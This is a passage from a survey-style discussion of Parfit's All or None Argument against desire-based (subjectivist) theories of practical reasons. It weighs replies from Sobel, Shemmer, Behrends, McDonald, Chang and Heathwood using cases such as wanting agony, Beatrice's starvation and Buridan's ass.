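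The other strategy is to find an opposing desire-based reason. Behrends takes the idea from Street's remarks about pain, but notes that she does not offer it as an objection herself. Street shares Parfit's view that pain includes a dislike of the sensation. If attitudes give reasons, that dislike should give one too. The person in Case Two would then have a reason to seek the agony, because they want it, and a possibly stronger reason to avoid it, because agony necessarily involves disliking the sensation.

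Behrends first replies that the person has no negative attitude towards the agony before it starts. Once it starts, they will dislike the sensation and have a reason to make it stop, but this does not by itself give them a reason to avoid starting it. The strategy therefore also needs the claim that attitudes we will have later can give us reasons now.

Parfit's restriction to present desires rules this claim out. Sobel points out that Parfit gives no argument for the restriction, although much depends on it. The restriction fits most of the people Parfit had in mind, however. Shemmer calls subjectivists who count only present desires "currentists", and lists J. L. Mackie, Williams, Harry Frankfurt, Schroeder and Street among them. Sobel's 2011 paper broke with this tradition.

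### Do future attitudes count now?

Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which, if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it later. Since people in agony have a reason to escape it, everyone would have a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they currently want.

The transfer principle may look like an objectivist rule, because it applies to people whether or not they care about their future. Sobel thinks it is no worse than the rule that we should take the means to our ends, which also applies to everyone. Neither rule requires us to care about anything in particular. The transfer principle gives a person reasons only if she comes to care about something, whatever that may be. Subjectivists also accept rules about the results of deliberation, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive (if you prefer A to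 B and B to C, you should prefer A to C). If Parfit still insists that the principle is not subjectivist, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the label and keep the view, since all our reasons would still come ultimately from concerns that we have no reason to have.

Chappell replies that this gives us a reason to *act* so as to avoid agony, but not a reason to *want* to avoid it. Sobel can answer that if we will later want to escape the agony, we have a reason to want to avoid it now. But this doesn't solve the problem, because we would have no reason for the later desire. If we later wanted the agony to continue, the principle would support that desire in the same way.

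Shemmer, who is also a subjectivist, thinks that the principle lacks a justification. Sobel says that following it serves the agent's concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count alongside present ones. Sobel also appeals to the fact that we are the same people over time. Shemmer objects that this would make past desires count as well. If two years ago I wanted to dig a ditch to protect my house from floods, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house, I have no reason to dig now. And the fact that my birthday in ten years will be mine does not imply that I should celebrate it today.

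Even if the principle covers only the future, it has odd results. Shemmer imagines knowing that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't think such a life would be wrong, but it doesn't attract him. It is hard to believe that he must start working now to help his future self get rich. The principle also doesn't settle how much weight future reasons should have. People differ greatly in how much they care about next year or the next thirty years, and we don't usually think nearly all of them are irrational.

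Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes count now, but only because of what we currently care about. People can adopt policies of taking their future seriously, and some of these policies have what he calls "constitutional protection". Just as an ordinary law can't override a constitution, certain present desires can't count as reasons to break or repeal such a policy. He defends these policies partly by arguing that we often mistake what we really care about. This is an attractive account of why a smoker might heed their future health despite a strong craving. But it helps little with Case Two, because the person there knows exactly what they care about, and none of it supports a policy of avoiding agony.

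Sobel's principle would help more if it were true, but Sobel meant it for the Agony Argument, in which the person is merely indifferent to future agony. Sobel sets aside cases in which a person's present values oppose their future ones, as when a decent person will one day become vicious and want to torture. Case Two looks like one of these difficult cases, since the person now wants to be in the state they will later want to escape.

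Even if the principle applies, the later reason must still outweigh the present one, and most subjectivists measure a reason's strength by the strength of the desire behind it. Step 3 is only the claim that a desire *could* give someone a decisive reason to seek agony, so to refute it, a subjectivist would have to show that the later reason is stronger in every possible case. Parfit could describe a case in which the present desire is so strong, or the agony so short, that the present reason is stronger. A subjectivist could prevent this by giving the avoidance of agony special weight, but that would mean treating some desires as more important because of what they are desires for.

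The strategy also works only for pain. Having a slim body, unlike being in agony, does not necessarily involve disliking anything, so in Starvation there is no built-in dislike to set against Beatrice's desire. Starving would hurt, but we can suppose that a drug removes the discomfort. Her future attitudes don't help either, because if she starves she will soon have none, and if she is kept alive with her values unchanged she will still want to starve. A subjectivist who outweighed the desire for agony would still have to agree with Street about Beatrice.

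## If absurd desires give no decisive reasons, does it follow that no desire gives any reason?

Even if nothing in the last two sections saves subjectivism, and Street is wrong about Beatrice, who would rather starve to death than lose her slim figure, it may not follow that desires never give us reasons. Steps 3 and 4 of the All or None Argument are about *decisive* reasons, while step 5 denies that desires give us *any* reason. People often have some reason to do something even when they have more reason not to. For example, the pleasure of another drink is a reason to have one, even for someone who has to drive home and clearly ought to refuse.

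Step 3 is meant to justify this inference. It is the claim that if all ideally considered telic desires could give us reasons, some of them could give us decisive reasons to do terrible things. Subjectivists have to accept this, because on their view the person in Case Two has no reason against the agony. But on hybrid theories, some reasons don't come from desires, and these could count against the agony.

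### A weak reason for agony

Behrends rejects step 3 because, on a hybrid theory, the person in Case Two can have both a desire-based reason to seek agony and a value-based reason to avoid it. The value-based reason presumably has something to do with how bad agony is. If it is always stronger, nobody could have a decisive reason to seek agony, but Ronnie's love of dancing can still give him a reason to go to the party.

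Parfit can hardly object to the value-based reason to avoid agony, because he thinks everyone has it. This reason is also the obvious explanation of step 4. What agony is like gives us such a strong reason not to seek it that we could not have a decisive reason to seek it. This explanation works equally well whether the desire for agony gives a weak reason or none.

A hybrid theorist could also object to step 1, depending on how we read it. If step 1 means only that the content of a desire makes no difference to *whether* the desire gives a reason, the hybrid theorist can accept it, as Behrends does. But only a subjectivist has to accept the stronger claim that Parfit's wording suggests, which is that if desires give us reasons, nothing else matters to what we should do.

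To illustrate the hybrid reply, suppose that a desire for agony gives someone a reason with a weight of 5 to seek it, and that the badness of agony gives them a reason with a weight of 50 to avoid it. They should avoid the agony, by a margin of 45. But if they wanted the agony a hundred times as much, the desire-based reason would have a weight of 500. If we simply add up the reasons, they should then seek the agony by a margin of 450, and step 3 is true after all. There is no obvious limit to how much someone could want something, so a hybrid theorist who weighs desire-based reasons by the strength of the desire, as most subjectivists do, reaches the same absurd result.

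Hybrid theorists therefore need an account of weight that involves more than addition. Behrends accepts this and argues that if our intuitions about Case Two are good enough to refute subjectivism, they are good enough to refute any theory of weight on which the desire gives the stronger reason. An acceptable theory must imply that the reason to avoid agony is stronger. *Problems and solutions for a hybrid approach to grounding practical normativity* (Behrends 2015) defends hybrid theories against the charges that they cannot account for weight, are needlessly complicated, and have implausible implications for how we deliberate.

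It is fair to test theories of weight against cases, but the test shows only which verdict a theory must give, not why that verdict is true. The simplest explanations don't work well. A hybrid theorist could cap desire-based reasons at 40, for example, however strong the desire. That rules out a desire-based reason of 500, but a shorter period of agony might give a reason of only 30 to avoid it, and someone who wanted that agony enough would have a decisive reason to seek it. Or value-based reasons could have absolute priority, so that desires counted only when the value-based reasons were evenly balanced. Then the slightest value-based advantage in staying at home would always defeat Ronnie's desire to dance.

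It seems more promising to let the weight of a desire-based reason depend on what the desire is for, so that a desire for agony gives very little reason, however strong it is. Subjectivists can't do this, but hybrid theorists can, because they already think that some aims are better than others. They would still need to explain why such a desire gives any reason at all.

### Could a desire for agony give no reason at all?

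A defender of Parfit might drop the word "decisive" from the argument. Step 3 would then be that if all desires of the relevant kind could give us reasons, we could have *some* reason to cause ourselves agony for its own sake. Step 4 would be that we could not have any reason to do so. The hybrid theorist could no longer answer the argument by saying that the reason to avoid agony is stronger, because even a weak reason to cause ourselves agony would contradict the new step 4.

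Behrends accepts the new step 3 but rejects the new step 4, using the forced choice in which Beatrice must die either by starving or in some other way that is equally bad for her. If she ought to choose the death she prefers, she has more reason to choose it than the other, and so she has some reason to choose it.

An objectivist might say that Beatrice's preference makes starving better for her, perhaps by making her last days less miserable. Behrends suggests making the other death slightly less bad to compensate, so that the two are equally bad for her once we count any such benefit. This is the right way to isolate the preference, but it also makes the intuition less secure. If the two deaths are equally bad for her, some people may think she has no more reason to choose one than the other.

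Parfit's defender could also give up the example of Beatrice and rely on the person in Case Two. If all desires of the relevant kind are alike, one desire that could never give a reason is enough to show that none could. So we should also apply the test to the desire for agony. Suppose the person must have either an hour of agony or an hour of some equally bad experience that they don't want. It would be reasonable to let them have the agony, but it is less clear that they have a reason to choose it.

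The forced choice also explains why Behrends has to limit the original step 4 to harms that the person could avoid. When everything else is equal, any reason that breaks the tie is decisive. With the invented numbers, if there is a reason of weight 50 against each option, a further reason of weight 5 is enough to decide between them. Anyone who uses a tie to show that absurd desires give *some* reason must accept that they sometimes give decisive ones.

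### The marathon runner and the mountain climber

Behrends thinks that the desire for agony gives a reason, but one that other reasons outweigh. Fritz McDonald, in *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism*, thinks that it gives no reason but that other desires do, and accuses Parfit of posing a false dilemma. McDonald imagines Mary, who cares deeply about running a marathon, and Clyde, who cares deeply about climbing a mountain. Neither is motivated by health or pleasure, and Mary knows that she might not enjoy the race. McDonald thinks that each has a reason to do what they care about, but no reason to do what the other cares about.

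According to McDonald, objectivists cannot explain why Mary and Clyde each have a reason to pursue their own goal but not the other's. If running marathons and climbing mountains are both good, Mary and Clyde each have a reason to do both, although each wants to do only one. If neither is good, they have no reason to do what they care about so much. If only one is good, either Mary or Clyde has no reason to pursue their goal.

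An objectivist can reasonably accept that both activities are good and that Mary has some reason to climb a mountain. There are countless worthwhile things that she will never do. McDonald objects that she would then be acting against what she has reason to do by not climbing, but this is a serious criticism only if her reason to climb is decisive. The objection blurs the distinction between some reason and decisive reason, which also causes trouble for Parfit. The objectivist will find it harder to explain why Mary has *more* reason to run than to climb if she wouldn't enjoy running more.

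The charge of false dilemma is also too quick. Parfit infers that either all desires of the relevant kind give reasons or none do from the claim that a desire's content makes no difference, rather than just assuming it. McDonald therefore needs to explain why Mary's desire gives a reason and a desire for agony doesn't. How deeply Mary cares can't explain this, because the person in Case Two might care just as deeply about agony. McDonald could say that a desire gives a reason only if its aim isn't bad, since a hybrid theorist can judge aims this way. But if Behrends is right about the forced choice, even a desire for something terrible can give a reason.

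### Doing what you feel like

Ruth Chang defends desire-based reasons with much more ordinary examples. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), she points out that even philosophers close to Parfit's view have allowed exceptions. Joseph Raz argues that desires don't give reasons, but thinks that if it doesn't matter whether you take a pear or a banana, and you want the banana, it is irrational to take the pear. T. M. Scanlon allows that feeling like taking one route home rather than another might be a reason to take it, though he regards such cases as trivial. Even trivial exceptions matter here because step 5 doesn't allow any exceptions.

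Chang's main example is Buridan's ass, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. Suppose the donkey feels like having the left bale. If it goes left, we need no further explanation, but if it goes right, we will be puzzled. Chang concludes that feeling like having the left bale is a reason to choose it.

Parfit traces our reasons to fulfil a desire to what makes its aim worth achieving or, failing that, to how the desire affects us. In Chang's account of Parfit's view, someone might have a reason to wear pink because the thought of wearing it fills them with glee, or a reason to get a haircut because they won't be able to concentrate on their work until they do. If there is neither sort of reason, Parfit treats the desire as a mere urge and thinks there is no reason to fulfil it.

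This explanation covers many cases, but Chang designs the donkey's choice to be one it doesn't cover. The bales are identical, so neither is more worth eating. The donkey needn't be pleased by the thought of the left bale or distressed to miss it. If it got the one on the right instead, it would eat that happily.

An objectivist could reply that the donkey has a reason to eat one of the bales but no reason to prefer either. Going with what it feels like eating would then be a sensible way to choose, as tossing a coin would be. Chang answers that our feelings often bear on a choice even when there is no tie to break. If I am choosing between an Italian and a Chinese meal, my feeling like Chinese counts in its favour from the start, even if the other reasons favour Italian. Someone's attraction to philosophy might even make their reasons favour it overall, despite stronger value-based reasons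 to become a doctor.

Parfit's explanation is harder to rule out in these cases, though. People usually enjoy a meal more when they feel like having it, and do better work in a career that attracts them. Chang's argument is clearest in the donkey's case, where almost nothing is at stake. When the stakes are higher, there are usually value-based reasons that could justify the choice instead.

Chang also thinks that what we feel like doing is sometimes irrelevant, as when we must choose between saving one drowning stranger and saving two. This suggests another answer to the desire with a weight of 500. If a desire is irrelevant to a choice, its strength doesn't matter. But a hybrid theorist would have to explain when desires are relevant, and why Beatrice's preference counts when she is bound to die but not when she could live.

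### Are likings a kind of desire?

If likings are a kind of desire, Sobel's counterexample to step 5 succeeds, because Parfit accepts that likings give us reasons. The problem is clearest in what Sobel's *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) calls matters of mere taste. One person has more reason to choose chocolate ice cream and another to choose strawberry, and this seems to be because they respond differently to the taste.

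Parfit gives several grounds for thinking that likings and dislikings are not desires. We can fulfil a desire to stop being in a painful state, either by getting rid of the sensation or by ceasing to dislike it, but it makes no sense to talk of fulfilling a dislike. We can want things in the future, but can only like or dislike sensations that we are having now. We can have reasons to want to avoid agony, but not to dislike the sensations involved. Parfit adds that likings can make our conscious states good, while desires can't. Sobel objects that this last claim assumes what Parfit needs to prove, and reports Parfit as saying that he did not intend it as an argument.

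Sobel replies that these points at most distinguish likings from *meta-hedonic* desires, such as the desire not to be in agony. Likings might still be desires of another kind. To find out which of two sensations someone likes more, we would naturally ask which they would prefer to have, purely for how it feels. Roger Crisp suggests a counterexample in which someone feeling serious pain for the first time briefly wants it because it is new, without enjoying it at all. Sobel seems right to answer that this person wants the pain for its novelty rather than for how it feels.

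Parfit used to call these likings "hedonic desires". When Chang put the objection to him, he agreed that he might have to qualify his claim that no desires give reasons, but insisted that hedonic desires are a peculiar exception because they can only be about present states. Chang finds it bizarre to treat this difference as so important. If two attitudes differ only in that one can also be about the future, it is hard to see why this difference should stop that one from giving reasons.

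Parfit might do better to say that likings, unlike desires, don't necessarily motivate us. Sobel thinks Parfit must believe this, since Parfit defines a desire very broadly as any state of being motivated or of wanting something and being disposed to bring it about. This may be true of mild likings, but it is hard to imagine someone intensely disliking a sensation without being at all disposed to escape it, and Parfit cares most about agony.

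Parfit could also give up the distinction and keep his conclusion. Heathwood (2011), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, argues that liking is partly made up of desire. We can't like an experience without being aware of it, which suggests that liking consists of awareness plus something else, most naturally a desire to be having the experience. On this view, to enjoy chocolate ice cream is to taste it while wanting to be having that experience. Heathwood still thinks that desires do not give us reasons in the sense that matters to this debate.

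One of Heathwood's arguments is that the reason to order chocolate comes from future enjoyment, so the desire involved is a future one, whereas Step 5 is about the desires we have now, after ideal deliberation. Even when I am enjoying the touch of velvet, my reason to keep touching it might depend on the enjoyment still to come.

The other argument is that the desire is only part of what gives the reason. Heathwood compares this with knowledge. If knowledge is worth having, we have a reason to acquire it. We can know only what is true, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true whenever we can. Similarly, enjoyment can give us a reason even if the desire it contains could not do so alone.

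This makes "no desire gives any reason" a more modest claim than it sounds. It would mean that no desire gives a reason by itself, although our desires can determine whether we have a reason. *Pain for Objectivists* counts a reason as desire-based if a desire is even part of what makes it true that we have it. Heathwood and Sobel could therefore agree about why someone should order chocolate and still disagree about whether a desire gives the reason.

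Heathwood makes a similar argument about well-being, but it is riskier for Parfit. Perhaps getting what we want while we still want it is good for us, and this combination, rather than the desire, gives us reasons. But then Beatrice benefits from having the figure she wants for as long as she lives, and so has a value-based reason to starve. Parfit could avoid this by appealing only to enjoyment rather than to desire fulfilment in general.

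### Would nothing matter if subjectivism were true?

Parfit concludes that if subjectivism is true, nothing matters, in the sense that we have no reason to care about anything. Subjectivism rules out value-based reasons, and the All or None Argument, if it works, rules out desire-based reasons too.

Parfit supports this conclusion in another way. According to subjectivists, all our reasons depend in the end on telic desires that we have no reason to have. He thinks that such desires can't give us reasons to do anything, and therefore that these theories are "built on sand".

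Sobel points out that Parfit can't rely on a general rule that an attitude gives us reasons only if we have a reason to have it. Parfit thinks we have no reason to like the sensations we like, yet he accepts that liking them gives us reasons. Parfit could use Heathwood's answer that the reason comes from the whole state of enjoyment, which is good to be in, rather than from the arbitrary desire within it. This answer works only for people who already believe that enjoyment is good whether or not we want it, and subjectivists don't believe that.

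McDonald replies that even if no goals were good, it would still matter to Mary whether she ran her marathon. Parfit can agree that she would care, because he denies only that she would have any reason to care or to run. McDonald also claims that her caring would give her a reason. But a world without values would also have no value-based reasons against seeking agony. In that world, a hybrid theory would have the same implications as subjectivism, and Behrends's reply to step 3 would no longer work. If Mary's desire still gave her a decisive reason to run, it is hard to see why someone else's desire couldn't give them a decisive reason to seek agony.

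It may not be so bad to accept this. Step 4 is compelling largely because agony seems bad whatever anyone wants. But we are now supposing that nothing is bad in that way, so it is not clear that we should still be confident in step 4. Parfit can show subjectivists that their view leaves them with no reasons only if they grant that nobody could have a decisive reason to seek agony, and Street does not grant this. On her view, things matter because people value them, and they would matter to Beatrice and to Mary in the same way.
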